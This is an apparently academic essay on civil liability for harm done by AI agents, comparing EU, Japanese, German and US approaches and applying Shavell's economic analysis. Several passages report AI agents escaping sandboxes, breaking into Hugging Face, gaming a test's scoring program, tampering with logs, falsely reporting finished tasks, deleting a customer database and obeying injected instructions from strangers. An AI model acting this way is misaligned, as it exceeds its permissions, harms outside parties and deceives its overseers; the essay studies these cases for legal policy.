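The agent break-ins of 2026 revived the issue in Europe. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, said members of several parties were concerned that the law does not fully protect people and businesses when AI companies run harmful experiments. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the European Commission's technology policy, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with autonomous agents.

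Parliament debated the directive's withdrawal on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal a big mistake and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, where everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. She wanted a liability law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, notes that the Commission stood by the withdrawal.

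Kokalari's reply is about preventing harm. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the AI Act, but a fine does not compensate the victim.

Van Sparrentak's comparison puts liability on developers, whereas Parliament's 2020 draft put it on operators. The 2020 approach may work better for agents still in testing, because product liability applies only to products that have reached the market. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was running them for its own purposes, so a strict liability rule for operators could have covered the break-in without proof of a defect.

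### Japan's guidance on existing law

Japan's government prefers to rely on existing law and voluntary guidelines, and to add new rules only for risks that businesses cannot be expected to deal with themselves. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published its *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* in April 2026 in response to complaints that legal uncertainty made companies hesitate to develop or use AI. It contains the view of METI's experts on how courts should apply negligence and product liability to AI. The guidance creates no new liability and does not bind the courts.

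The experts distinguish AI systems by how businesses use them. An assistive system informs a person who makes the final decision, and that person must be as careful as someone working without AI. In one example, a delivery driver follows a route-planning system onto a narrow road and runs off it. He is probably negligent because he could see the road and the system could not, so his employer has to pay. The florist's chatbot is also assistive, since she reads every letter before sending it.

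A substitutive system works without a final human decision. It qualifies only if it brings benefits that would be hard to achieve with a person involved, such as handling huge volumes of work, and if the whole process is at least as safe and accurate as a reasonable person. The business then has a duty to design the process well and keep checking that it works, but it does not have to catch every mistake.

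The experts took this idea from Supreme Court decisions of 1993 and 2003 about strangers who withdrew other people's money from cash machines. No bank employee had decided to pay out the money, so the bank's liability depended on how well it had set up and managed the system. The comparison is weaker when outsiders are involved, because bank customers choose their bank and agree to its terms, while the bakery never agreed to rely on the florist's agent.

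### A robot in a warehouse

METI's longest example concerns a logistics company whose autonomous robot carries goods around a warehouse and hits a worker. The experts consider three possible causes:

- A programming error makes the robot brake too late. The manufacturer is probably liable for a design defect. The company probably is not, because it could hardly have prepared for such an error.
- The company has neglected to clean the sensors, although the manufacturer explained why this was necessary. The company may well be liable. The manufacturer probably is not, provided that the robot had some safeguard, such as a warning about weak sensors.
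- The worker is carrying a large stepladder sideways, so the robot's camera does not recognise a person, and the worker then steps suddenly into its path. The company may be liable for not stopping the robots while the worker dealt with a problem in the warehouse. The manufacturer probably is not, if it had explained the camera's limits.

If a driverless van had hit a pedestrian, Article 3 of Japan's vehicle law would have put the burden of proof on the operator in each case. After a programming error like the first one, the operator could not have proved there was no defect. The warehouse worker, by contrast, has to find out what went wrong before knowing whom to sue, and then has to prove it. If the company had taken every reasonable precaution and the robot had no defect, neither the company nor the manufacturer would owe the worker anything. Japan's workplace accident insurance would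 still cover some of the loss, such as medical costs, but it might not cover someone who was not an employee.

The experts disagreed about errors that a manufacturer introduces through a software update, because courts look for defects that existed at delivery. Some experts would count such an error as a defect only if the robot already had a defect at delivery that made an update necessary. Others would treat each update as a new delivery of the software. The second view suits AI agents better, because their developers change them often. In Japan, however, an agent that is pure software is not a product.

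In another version of the example, a worker follows advice from a language model used to help maintain the robot and disables a safeguard on an overheating battery. The battery catches fire and destroys the company's goods. If the manufacturer had offered the model as a substitute for a technician, the experts would compare its advice with what an ordinary technician would have done, and would probably find a defect. Even if the manufacturer had offered it only as an aid, the robot might be defective because the worker could switch off the safeguard. The company might recover less than its full loss if it had not taught its workers to question dangerous advice.

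### An agent that misinforms a customer

In METI's example of an AI agent, a company sells online courses. A customer asks the company's support agent whether a public subsidy covers a course. The company's own records show that it does not, but the agent relies on information from the internet and answers that it does. The customer enrols and later discovers the mistake.

The company could justify letting the agent answer without human review on the grounds that customers get faster replies, especially at night and on holidays. The experts would then ask whether the company had made sure that questions about subsidies got accurate answers, if necessary by passing them to an employee. They would also consider whether it had used past mistakes to improve the system and told customers they were dealing with an AI. If the company had taken all reasonable measures, the customer might have to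 bear the loss.

If the agent was not reliable enough to work alone, the company should have had an employee check its answers, and may be liable for failing to do so. The developer's liability depends on whether it designed the agent to handle outside information properly and explained the agent's limits. The experts considered it too early to be more specific because methods for assessing agents' risks are still changing quickly.

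The burden of proof in Article 3 would help this customer if it also applied to financial loss. The company would then have to show that its agent had no defect, which would be hard when the agent had ignored the company's records.

Existing Japanese law gives victims some help with proof. A court can order a company to produce documents, and may accept the victim's account of their contents if the company refuses. Courts have also presumed a defect when someone used a product normally and an abnormal event caused harm. METI's experts warn that this presumption may be hard to apply to autonomous machines, because it is often unclear what counts as abnormal behaviour.

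The experts share Herbosch's concern about causation. Suppose a factory used an inspection system that detects 70 per cent of foreign objects when it should have used one that detects 90 per cent. Someone injured by an object the system missed cannot easily show that the better one would have detected it. In some lawsuits over Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning, courts awarded damages in proportion to the probability that the claimant had the disease. The experts think courts could rarely do the same for AI, partly because the probabilities would be hard to estimate.

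METI's approach is very different from that of the transport ministry, whose panel had decided a year earlier to keep robotaxi companies liable under Article 3. But the transport ministry already had a statute that made operators liable, while METI's experts had set out only to interpret the general law, so their guidance does not show that Japan has considered and rejected operator liability for AI agents.

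### The American bills

California's Assembly Bill 316 bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, a rule similar to one in Parliament's 2020 draft. But the draft would also have made some operators strictly liable and required the rest to prove they had been careful, whereas California left the burden of proof on the victim. The florist could still argue in a Californian court that she had been careful, and she would probably win.

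President Trump's administration also favours existing liability law over new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build. This argument is less convincing because existing law does not clearly make them liable. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents establish who pays for the harm agents do, or how careful developers must be. The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent acted by itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and that nobody would be liable.

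Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a bill on hacking by AI agents. It would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Graham reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill (*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

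Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. The bill's standard for deployers is therefore further from strict liability for vehicle operators than ordinary negligence law is. The standard for developers may be stricter, since Stanciuc describes their duty as putting reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. The bill's prospects are uncertain, because most of the other Republicans at Hawley's Senate hearing on 30 September were more concerned about competition with China.

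Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, would go further. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that her CLAIM Act, still a draft in October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, also urged Congress at the hearing to make developers strictly liable, although he believes existing state law could already hold AI companies accountable in many cases.

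If Trahan's bill became law and covered the cooler agent, the bakery could claim damages from the agent's developer without proving that anyone was careless. The florist would probably still owe the bakery nothing unless it proved that she was at fault, unlike a German vehicle keeper, who is liable without fault.

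## Who the operator of an AI agent would be, and for which harms

A legislature that wanted to treat the florist with the cooler agent like a German vehicle keeper could adapt the German rules almost point by point:

1. Anyone who runs an AI agent on their own account must pay for the injuries and property damage it causes in operation, however careful they were.
2. They owe nothing if force majeure caused the harm, and less if the victim was careless.
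3. Someone who uses the agent without the operator's knowledge and consent is liable in the operator's place. The operator is liable too if their own fault made this possible.
4. The rule does not cover software whose credentials do not allow it to change anything.

This adapted rule is easy to apply to the cooler agent, where the florist pays for the freezer. It works less well for an agent that another company hosts and updates, one that nobody authorised, or one that costs people money without damaging anything.

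### Frontend and backend operators

Germany's test for a vehicle's keeper and Japan's test of control and benefit both point to the florist as the operator. She chose to let an agent run the coolers, gave it access to the switches, could have turned it off and would have kept the savings. But the supplier, not the florist, could change how the agent worked, and could do so overnight for every customer.

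*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report for the European Commission by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, distinguishes two kinds of operator. The frontend operator is the person who primarily decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it. The backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential, ongoing support. For a privately owned self-driving car, the frontend operator is the owner, who decides whether to take it shopping or on a business trip. The backend operator is the company that updates the software and map data and decides when the car needs maintenance.

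The group would make only the operator with more control over the risk strictly liable. It did not want to compare the operators' benefits, which are hard to measure. It expected the frontend operator to have more control in most cases, but thought that as systems became more autonomous, updates could matter more than the decision to switch a system on.

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), which contains the draft regulation, uses broader definitions:

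- A frontend operator is any person or organisation that has a degree of control over a risk connected with the system's operation and functioning, and that benefits from its operation.
- A backend operator is any person or organisation that continuously defines the features of the technology and provides data and an essential support service, and so also has a degree of control over that risk.
- Control is any action that influences how the system operates, and thus how far it exposes other people to its risks. Determining the input is enough.

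Under these definitions, PocketOS was the frontend operator of the agent that deleted its database. The maker of Cursor was probably a backend operator, and Anthropic arguably was too, since the agent depended on Anthropic's model at every step. Railway, which stored the data, was neither because it had no part in running the agent.

Under the Expert Group's rule, a court would have to compare how much control each of these companies had before it could decide which one was strictly liable. Parliament's draft avoids this by making every operator liable for the full amount. However, the draft counts a backend operator as an operator only if EU product liability law does not already cover it. In 2020 it was unclear whether that law applied to software, but the new directive covers it. Most developers of agents would therefore now fall outside the draft's definition, often leaving the customer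 as the only strictly liable operator. Victims could claim from those developers only by proving a defect.

The Expert Group conceded that its test could create uncertainty and wanted legislators to name the liable operator for each technology where possible. Bertolini suggests that the EU could replace the term "operator" with the AI Act's categories of provider and deployer. Naming the deployer is the simplest solution for agents that businesses use. The rental firms knew they were dealing with PocketOS, but had no reason to know which model its programmers used.

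### Employees and private users

Suppose the florist's bookkeeper, without asking, connects a free agent to the shop's accounts to chase unpaid invoices, and the agent deletes files from a folder that a wedding planner shares with the shop. She brought her own agent, which is more like making deliveries in her own car than taking the florist's van, so a German court might well regard her, not the florist, as the keeper. If she had misused the florist's agent, the third point of the adapted rule would apply, as it does to someone who takes a van without the keeper's consent.

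That would be a poor result for the wedding planner. The agent used the shop's access to do the shop's work, and she could not have known who had installed it. The Japanese approach to employees who borrow the firm's car suits this case better, because it considers how the trip looks from outside. A firm can also restrict which software connects to its accounts. Parliament's draft would excuse the operator of a lower-risk system if somebody activated it without the operator's knowledge and the operator had taken all reasonable and necessary measures to prevent this. The wedding planner's claim would then depend on how well the florist had secured her accounts, and the parties would again be arguing about care.

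Private individuals run agents too. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested six personal agents built with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to email, files and other tools. They define an agent's owner as the person who sets it up, has administrative control over it and can change or withdraw its permissions, and the provider as the organisation that supplies the model. The agents could run any command on their own machines and rewrite their own instructions. Someone who sets up such an agent at home resembles the keeper of a private car, and there is no obvious reason to treat them more leniently than the car's keeper.

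A person who uses a ready-made assistant in a phone app is more like a passenger in a Japanese robotaxi, who can choose a destination but is not the operator. The company behind the app decides what the assistant may do without asking the user. It would make sense to treat whoever sets these permissions as the operator, but the company could ask its customers to approve a page of permissions and then claim that they had set them. For consumer products, a statute could therefore presume that the company is the operator.

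### Unknown operators

Four of the agents in the study used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A developer that publishes such a model but provides no continuing support is not a backend operator. The operator is whoever runs the model, but a victim may never find out who that is. The Expert Group recommended a compensation fund for harm from unidentified technology wherever insurance is compulsory, like the funds that pay the victims of hit-and-run drivers.

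Complete anonymity may be less common than it sounds. Shapira and colleagues ran their agents on virtual machines at Fly.io, and hosting companies like it usually know who pays for a machine. A statute could require them to give victims that person's name, much as a vehicle register links a number plate to a keeper. This would not help victims identify someone who runs the model on a home computer.

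### Agents that start other agents

*Operational Agency* describes a user who asks an agent, CreatorBot, for a report on market trends. CreatorBot designs and launches several other agents, the ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful and general, and she neither knew about the copying nor could supervise it, so she is not liable on the usual grounds in American law.

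Her ignorance would not matter under strict liability, provided the rule covered copyright infringement, which the adapted rule does not. She started CreatorBot on her own account, and the ScraperBots worked for her benefit, so she is the operator of all of them. If CreatorBot had instead paid another company's agent to collect the data, that company would be the agent's operator, because it decides how the agent works and earns the fee. In the same way, a haulage firm remains the keeper of a lorry it sends out for a customer. To identify the operator, courts could check whose account paid for the computing and whose credentials the agent used.

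Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, asks whether an agent may delegate work to other agents at all, and warns that monitoring may not be effective when agents work at superhuman speed and scale. Even a user who could not effectively monitor the ScraperBots could have chosen an agent that is unable to start others, whereas the people whose work the ScraperBots copied had no such choice. This is a reason to make the user pay for what the ScraperBots did, though it may seem unfair.

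### The break-in at Hugging Face

Sometimes the developer and the deployer are the same company, as when OpenAI tested about 1,200 experimental agents in July 2026 on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent ran in a separate sandbox, meant to isolate it from the other agents and from outside systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked on the whole test, and that they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

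The agents coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They apparently wanted to learn how the scoring program worked.

These findings come from an investigation by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In the full report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

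OpenAI, which ran the agents for its own purposes and could stop them, would clearly be the operator. Under Parliament's draft, the operator rules take precedence over product liability when the only operator is also the producer. If the draft had applied and classed the agents as high-risk, OpenAI could not have argued in its defense that the sandboxes were well designed or that the agents had acted autonomously. OpenAI might have objected that it was only testing the agents and had not put them to use, but the agents attacked a real company, and the danger to it did not depend on why OpenAI was running them.

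California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that this appears to be the first suit by a US state over the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

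The lawsuit shows how much depends on fault under existing law. Bonta says OpenAI knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight, and *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports the state's claim that a lack of safeguards led to the hack. OpenAI replies that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). This reply might help in a negligence case, where a court compares the defendant with other careful companies, but it would be irrelevant under strict liability.

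California is asking for civil penalties and changes to OpenAI's business practices, neither of which would compensate Hugging Face. The adapted rule might not compensate it either, because a rule copied from vehicle law covers only injury and property damage. The typical losses from a break-in are staff time spent investigating it and money spent securing the company's systems.

### Injury, property damage and lost data

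The bakery's freezer and stock are property, so the adapted rule covers them. It would normally also cover the sales the bakery loses while waiting for a new freezer, because that loss results from damage to its own property. A café that usually buys its cakes from the bakery and has none to sell that week has no claim, because its loss is purely financial.

| Harm | Example | German vehicle law | Article 3 in Japan | Parliament's draft, high-risk systems |
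|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | A robot breaks a passer-by's leg | Covered | Covered | Up to €2 million |
| Property damage | The bakery's freezer | Covered | Not covered | Up to €1 million |
| Lost data | A company's deleted records | Unclear | Not covered | Unclear |
| Purely financial loss | The café's lost sales | Not covered | Not covered | Only if it results from "significant immaterial harm" |

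Lost data is the awkward case. The Expert Group notes that courts in some countries treat the loss of files as damage to the disk that held them. This works when the victim owns the disk, but not when the files are on a cloud company's servers. The group did not want to treat all data as property, because everyone constantly accesses and changes data that others control, and the potential liability could become excessive. It would allow claims for lost data in four situations:

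- The parties have a contract that makes one of them liable.
- The damage interferes with a property right in the storage medium, or with a similar protected interest.
- The conduct breaks a criminal law or another binding rule meant to prevent such damage.
- Someone intended to cause harm.

If an agent accidentally deletes a stranger's cloud files, the loss may fit none of these. There is no contract, the victim does not own the disk, and nobody intended the deletion, so there may be no crime either. A law on agents would therefore have to cover lost data explicitly. It could limit compensation to the cost of restoring or rebuilding the data, so courts would not have to decide what the data was worth.

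### Purely financial loss

Agents that do office work can pay the wrong supplier, cancel a booking or misinform a customer, but they rarely injure anyone or break anything. If the law on agents excluded purely financial loss, as vehicle law mostly does, it would leave out most of the harm these agents cause.

The main reason for the exclusion is fear of unlimited claims. A crash injures a limited number of people, but it can delay thousands, and each delay may cost someone else money. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 case about careless accountants, the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The PocketOS deletion could have spread losses in this way. The rental firms lost a Saturday's work, some of their customers may have missed a wedding or a meeting, and the people they were going to meet may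 have lost money too. An insurer could hardly estimate the total in advance.

Two other arguments support the exclusion. First, one person's financial loss is often another's gain, as when a customer who cannot get a car rents from a competitor, so the claims can add up to more than society has lost. Second, businesses can protect themselves by contract. The rental firms could have asked PocketOS to promise compensation for lost bookings.

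These arguments are much weaker for the people an agent affects directly. When agents break into a company's systems, the company is the one obvious victim, its repair costs are easy to document, and it has no contract with the operator. The fear of unlimited claims is a good reason to limit claims for indirect losses, but it does not justify refusing the claim of the company itself.

The law could cap the operator's liability for the chain of losses. Parliament's draft sets a total of 1 million euros for everyone who suffers property damage or financial loss from the same operation of a system. If a deletion cost 200 rental firms 15,000 euros each, their losses would total 3 million euros, and each firm would receive 5,000. A cap makes the operator's risk easier to insure. But a court would still have to examine 200 claims, and if remote victims could also claim, the direct victims would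 receive less.

The law could instead list the harms it covers. Parliament's draft covers financial loss only if it results from significant immaterial harm, which requires considerable detriment, a demonstrable impairment of the victim's personal interests and a verifiable economic loss. A consultant who loses clients because an agent published false accusations about her would probably qualify. A rental firm that loses a day's business might not, since it is hard to say which personal interest the agent impaired. A more useful list for agents would cover deleted or altered data, unauthorised payments and intrusion into computer systems, and would allow claims only by the person whose data, money or system was affected. Hugging Face could then recover its repair costs. The rental firms could recover the cost of rebuilding their bookings if the law treated the bookings as theirs, but the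 people waiting at the counter could not claim from PocketOS.

Parliament also wanted to list the high-risk systems and the sectors where people use them, and to have the Commission review the list at least every six months. Bertolini had already argued in a 2020 study that nobody had the data to calculate how significant these risks were, and that a system for medical diagnosis is not necessarily less risky than a driverless car. He favoured separate rules for each class of application. Bertolini and Episcopo, in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, also criticise the distinction between high and low risk because it could create legal uncertainty.

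A list of sectors works poorly for agents because the same agent can sort invoices and run the coolers. The Expert Group's criteria would exclude nearly all agents, because it had in mind objects of a certain weight and speed that move in public spaces. It thought smart home appliances would typically not qualify.

Parliament planned for omissions from its list. If an unlisted system repeatedly caused serious harm, its operator would still be strictly liable. If the Commission then added the system to the list, strict liability would apply from the first proven incident. This protects victims better than the "one free bite" rule for dogs, because even the first victim could eventually claim under strict liability. But operators could not know in advance which rule applied to them, so they would find it hard to buy the right insurance.

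### Force majeure and the victim's own fault

Force majeure would rarely help the operator of an agent, because storms and power cuts usually stop software and seldom make it do something harmful. An exception might be an earthquake that cuts the connection while an agent is moving a client's records to a new server, after it has deleted the old copy but before the new one is complete. But a court would probably find even that loss avoidable, since the agent could have checked the new copy before deleting the old one. A faulty update from the developer would not count as force majeure either if courts treated it like a failure inside a vehicle, so the florist would have to pay for harm caused by a change she had not requested and might not know about.

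The victim's own fault is likely to matter more often. Under Parliament's draft, it reduces the award, or removes it if the victim is solely to blame, and both sides may use the system's data as evidence. A pedestrian can do little to protect herself from a car except watch where she is going, but a company can keep backups, update its software and limit access to its systems. Courts would have to decide how much of this to expect. It seems reasonable to reduce the award of a company that kept no backups, since it needs them for many other reasons. If courts also expected every small business to defend itself against other people's agents, much of the loss would fall back on the victims strict liability is supposed to protect.

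If the victim also has an agent, the Expert Group would apply the same rules to both sides. If the bakery's own agent had made the damage worse by repeatedly restarting the freezer, the bakery would bear part of the loss even if it had been careful. German law treats the keepers of two colliding vehicles similarly.

### Manipulation by outsiders

If an intruder steals the florist's password and uses her agent to attack the bakery, the third point of the adapted rule applies, as it would to a hacked shuttle. The bakery can claim only from the intruder, unless the florist was careless with the password.

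Many attackers can misuse an agent without a password by planting an instruction in an email or on a web page that the agent will read. Shapira and colleagues had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to make the team's agents fail. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and accepted false identities. They also resisted some attempts, and in one case refused to help with a forged email. The study was exploratory, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

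An agent that follows a stranger's instructions is more like a car with bad brakes than a stolen car. The florist is still using it for her own purposes, and the weakness is in the agent, so she should remain liable, even though this seems harsh when a criminal wrote the instruction. Parliament's draft offers a compromise for lower-risk systems, making the operator pay if the person who interfered with the system is untraceable or has no money. The victim gets paid, and an operator who finds a solvent attacker avoids the loss. The Expert Group proposed a public compensation scheme for victims of cybercrime, but only for serious personal injuries, so it would rarely help people harmed by an office agent.

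### Proving what the agent did

Even under strict liability, the victim must prove that the defendant's agent caused the harm. The Expert Group gives the example of a shop's delivery robot that injures a pedestrian. The robot may have been defective, the shop may have skipped an update, an employee may have overloaded it, a hacker may have manipulated it, teenagers may have jumped on it, or a roof tile may have fallen on the pedestrian. If the causes on the shop's side are together much more likely than all the others, the group would require the shop to prove that none of them caused the injury.

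Under strict liability, if the robot ran into the pedestrian, the shop pays whether the cause was a defect, a missed update or an overload, so she does not need to know which it was. The cause still matters only if it was the roof tile, or perhaps the hacker or the teenagers.

The same advantage applies to the break-in at Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, which could take weeks or months. The answers are important for preventing another incident, and a court might need some of them to judge whether OpenAI was negligent. Under strict liability, a claimant would have to prove only that OpenAI's agents broke in and what the break-in cost.

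The victim still needs a record of what the agent did. The Expert Group would require producers to build logging into their products where this is proportionate. If the log is missing or the operator refuses to disclose it, the court would presume that the log would have supported the victim's case, unless the operator proves otherwise. An operator who must pay only because the product kept no log could recover the money from the producer.

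A log is good evidence only if the agent cannot change it. Greenblatt reports that the agents in the OpenAI test tried to tamper with logs, and according to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported finishing a task that it had not finished. A law on logging should therefore require operators to keep their logs somewhere the agent cannot write to. The victim's own records also help, but a small bakery is unlikely to have any.

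Finally, the victim must find out whose agent it was. A car's number plate leads to its keeper through a public register, but a company that finds its files deleted may see only an unfamiliar account or network address. Shapira and colleagues note that NIST, the American standards agency, made agent identity a priority of an initiative it announced in February 2026. An agent could carry an identifier that a registrar or hosting company links to its operator, whose name could stay private until somebody has a claim. Criminals would forge or omit identifiers, as they do with number plates. But websites and payment services could refuse to deal with agents that lack a valid one, which would make unidentified agents less useful to other operators.

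## Whether strict liability would make deployers more careful

Strict liability makes AI agents safer only if deployers respond by using better safeguards or by running agents less. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) provides the standard economic analysis of that response.

### Care and activity level

In Shavell's simplest case, the injurer and the victim are strangers and only the injurer can reduce the risk. The injurer decides how much care to take (x) and how much of the activity to do (y). Each unit of activity causes other people an expected loss of l(x), which falls as care rises. If a(x, y) is what the activity is worth to the injurer after the cost of care, the net benefit to society is:

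a(x, y) − y × l(x)

Under strict liability the injurer pays for the losses it causes, so its profit reflects them, and the choice that is best for the injurer is also best for society. Under negligence the injurer owes nothing once it has taken the care that courts require. It therefore takes that care but keeps expanding the activity as long as doing more brings it any benefit, because it doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. Shavell gives the example of motorists who drive carefully but make trips that are hardly worth making, since pedestrians bear the remaining risk.

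Suppose an AI agent does a task worth 6 euros to the company deploying it. Each time, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the agent causes outsiders a loss of 1 million euros, so the expected loss is 10 euros. Safeguards costing 3 euros per task reduce the chance to 1 in 250,000 and the expected loss to 4 euros. The full cost is then 7 euros, more than the task is worth, so the company should not have the agent do it.

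Under negligence, the company runs the task anyway. It buys the safeguards, because a court would call it careless to save 3 euros at an expected cost of 6 to other people. It then owes nothing for accidents and gains 3 euros per task. If companies run the task a million times, they gain 3 million euros, and outsiders lose about 4 million in four accidents. Under strict liability, the company would bear all 7 euros per task, 3 for safeguards and 4 for expected accidents, so it would not run the task.

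Both rules give this company a reason to use the safeguards if it runs the task. Strict liability doesn't make it take more care with each task, but it does make it run fewer tasks. Under either rule, companies don't run tasks worth less than 3 euros, and they run tasks worth more than 7 euros with safeguards. The rules lead to different behaviour only for tasks worth between 3 and 7 euros. A great many agent tasks may fall in that range, because agents make it cheap to do things that nobody would pay a person to do.

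If the company sells the agent's work, strict liability raises the price and so reduces how much the agent is used. In Shavell's example, taxi drivers who have to pay for the pedestrians they injure raise their fares, and people take fewer taxis. When the victims are customers who know the risk, negligence works just as well, because they already take the risk into account when they decide whether to buy. Shavell finds that strict liability works better when customers misjudge a risk, and PocketOS's customers could hardly have known that a coding agent was able to delete their bookings. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, favours liability without fault for some kinds of AI. For financial and legal AI, he would impose it only when a system fails to carry out an instruction properly, and would keep a heightened duty of care for bad advice.

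In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) argues that American courts are wrong to reserve strict liability for uncommon activities. His earlier analysis gives no reason for this restriction either, since a common activity can also do more harm than it is worth.

The case for strict liability in the example assumes that the deployer can affect the risk, knows how large it is and has the money to pay. Strict liability also has a larger advantage over negligence if courts are bad at judging how much care is enough.

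### What a deployer can change

Some of the risk depends on things only the florist can find out, such as the fact that her coolers share a supply with the bakery's freezer. This counts against critics of deployer liability, who conclude that she is the wrong person to pay because she cannot retrain the model. She can still choose between agents, limit her agent's credentials, require approval for some actions or go back to switching the coolers herself.

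Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) support the critics with a formal model in *Liability for robots II*. They would make operators and victims pay for accidents caused by their own negligence, and manufacturers pay for the rest. A manufacturer can pass its liability on to operators by charging a fee for each use. In the example, the developer would add 4 euros to the price of each task, so the company would again face a cost of 7 euros and would not run the task. Developer liability could therefore reduce activity as effectively as deployer liability if the fee depends on use. A flat subscription would not have this effect, because one more task would cost the customer nothing.

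Guerra and colleagues doubt that operator liability would push manufacturers to make safer robots as effectively as manufacturer liability would push buyers to choose them. Buyers usually can't tell how safe a robot is, so they won't pay more for a safer one, and the manufacturer earns nothing by improving it. If manufacturers pay for accidents, safer robots become cheaper, and buyers choose them even if they know nothing about safety. The model excludes robots over which no human has any control, but control includes even maintenance and attention to warnings, so most deployers of agents have enough for the model to apply.

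The effect of making users liable depends mainly on whether they can recognise a safe product. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, summarise Hay and Spier's earlier finding that it is best to make users alone liable if they can pay for the harm they cause and can see what manufacturers invest in safety. Users then demand safer products because buying them saves money. De Chiara and colleagues study the opposite case, in which an expert, such as a doctor, cannot see how much the developer has invested in accuracy. Making the expert liable leads to the right amount of checking and the right decisions about when to rely on the AI, but it gives the developer no reason to invest. De Chiara and colleagues therefore favour it only when checking is critical and the expert would not do it without liability. Once the technology is accurate enough to work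 unchecked, they would make the developer liable.

That is awkward for supporters of deployer liability, because the cooler agent is useful because nobody has to watch it. The model fits the florist's chatbot better. Its expert can check an answer or decide against a risky course, but cannot restrict credentials or keep backups, as deployers of agents do. It is also uncertain whether a liable developer would invest more in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines one case in which the provider of an AI model recovers its liability through higher fees, and investment in safety stays the same.

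### What a deployer knows

A deployer can weigh a risk only with some idea of how large it is. If the florist ran the task in the example once a day without safeguards, she would wait about 270 years, on average, for an accident. Judging from her own experience, she would think the agent was perfectly safe. The developer sees far more tasks, but each update to the agent may change the risk.

PocketOS had its own data at stake and still overlooked the risk. The prospect of paying the rental firms as well would have helped only if it had led somebody to check what the access token allowed.

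Overconfidence weakens the incentive to take care more under strict liability than under negligence. Suppose the company believes that the risk is only 40 per cent of its true level. Under strict liability it expects to pay 4 euros per task without safeguards and 4.60 with them (3 for the safeguards and 1.60 in damages), so it does not buy them. Under negligence it would owe no damages if it had the safeguards, so it compares 4 euros with 3 and buys them. A company can also follow a court's standard without understanding the risk behind it, just as a driver can obey a speed limit without knowing accident statistics.

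Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model a user who relies on an AI system's predictions but can also put effort into their own judgement. If the user knows how accurate the system is, the best rule makes the user pay for all the harm. The price the user is willing to pay for the system then reflects the expected damages, so the manufacturer invests the right amount in accuracy. If the user overestimates the accuracy, they put in too little effort, and the manufacturer can profit from the mistake. Making the manufacturer pay a share of the damages may then be better. The systems in this model advise a human, who makes the final decision. Overconfidence may do more damage with agents, because no human decision follows that could correct the agent's errors.

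### What courts can judge

The negligence calculation assumed that a court would recognise the safeguards as necessary. If the court had never heard of them, the company would run the task without them to save the 3 euros, leaving outsiders with an expected loss of 10 euros. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for the accidents whether or not the court knew about the safeguards.

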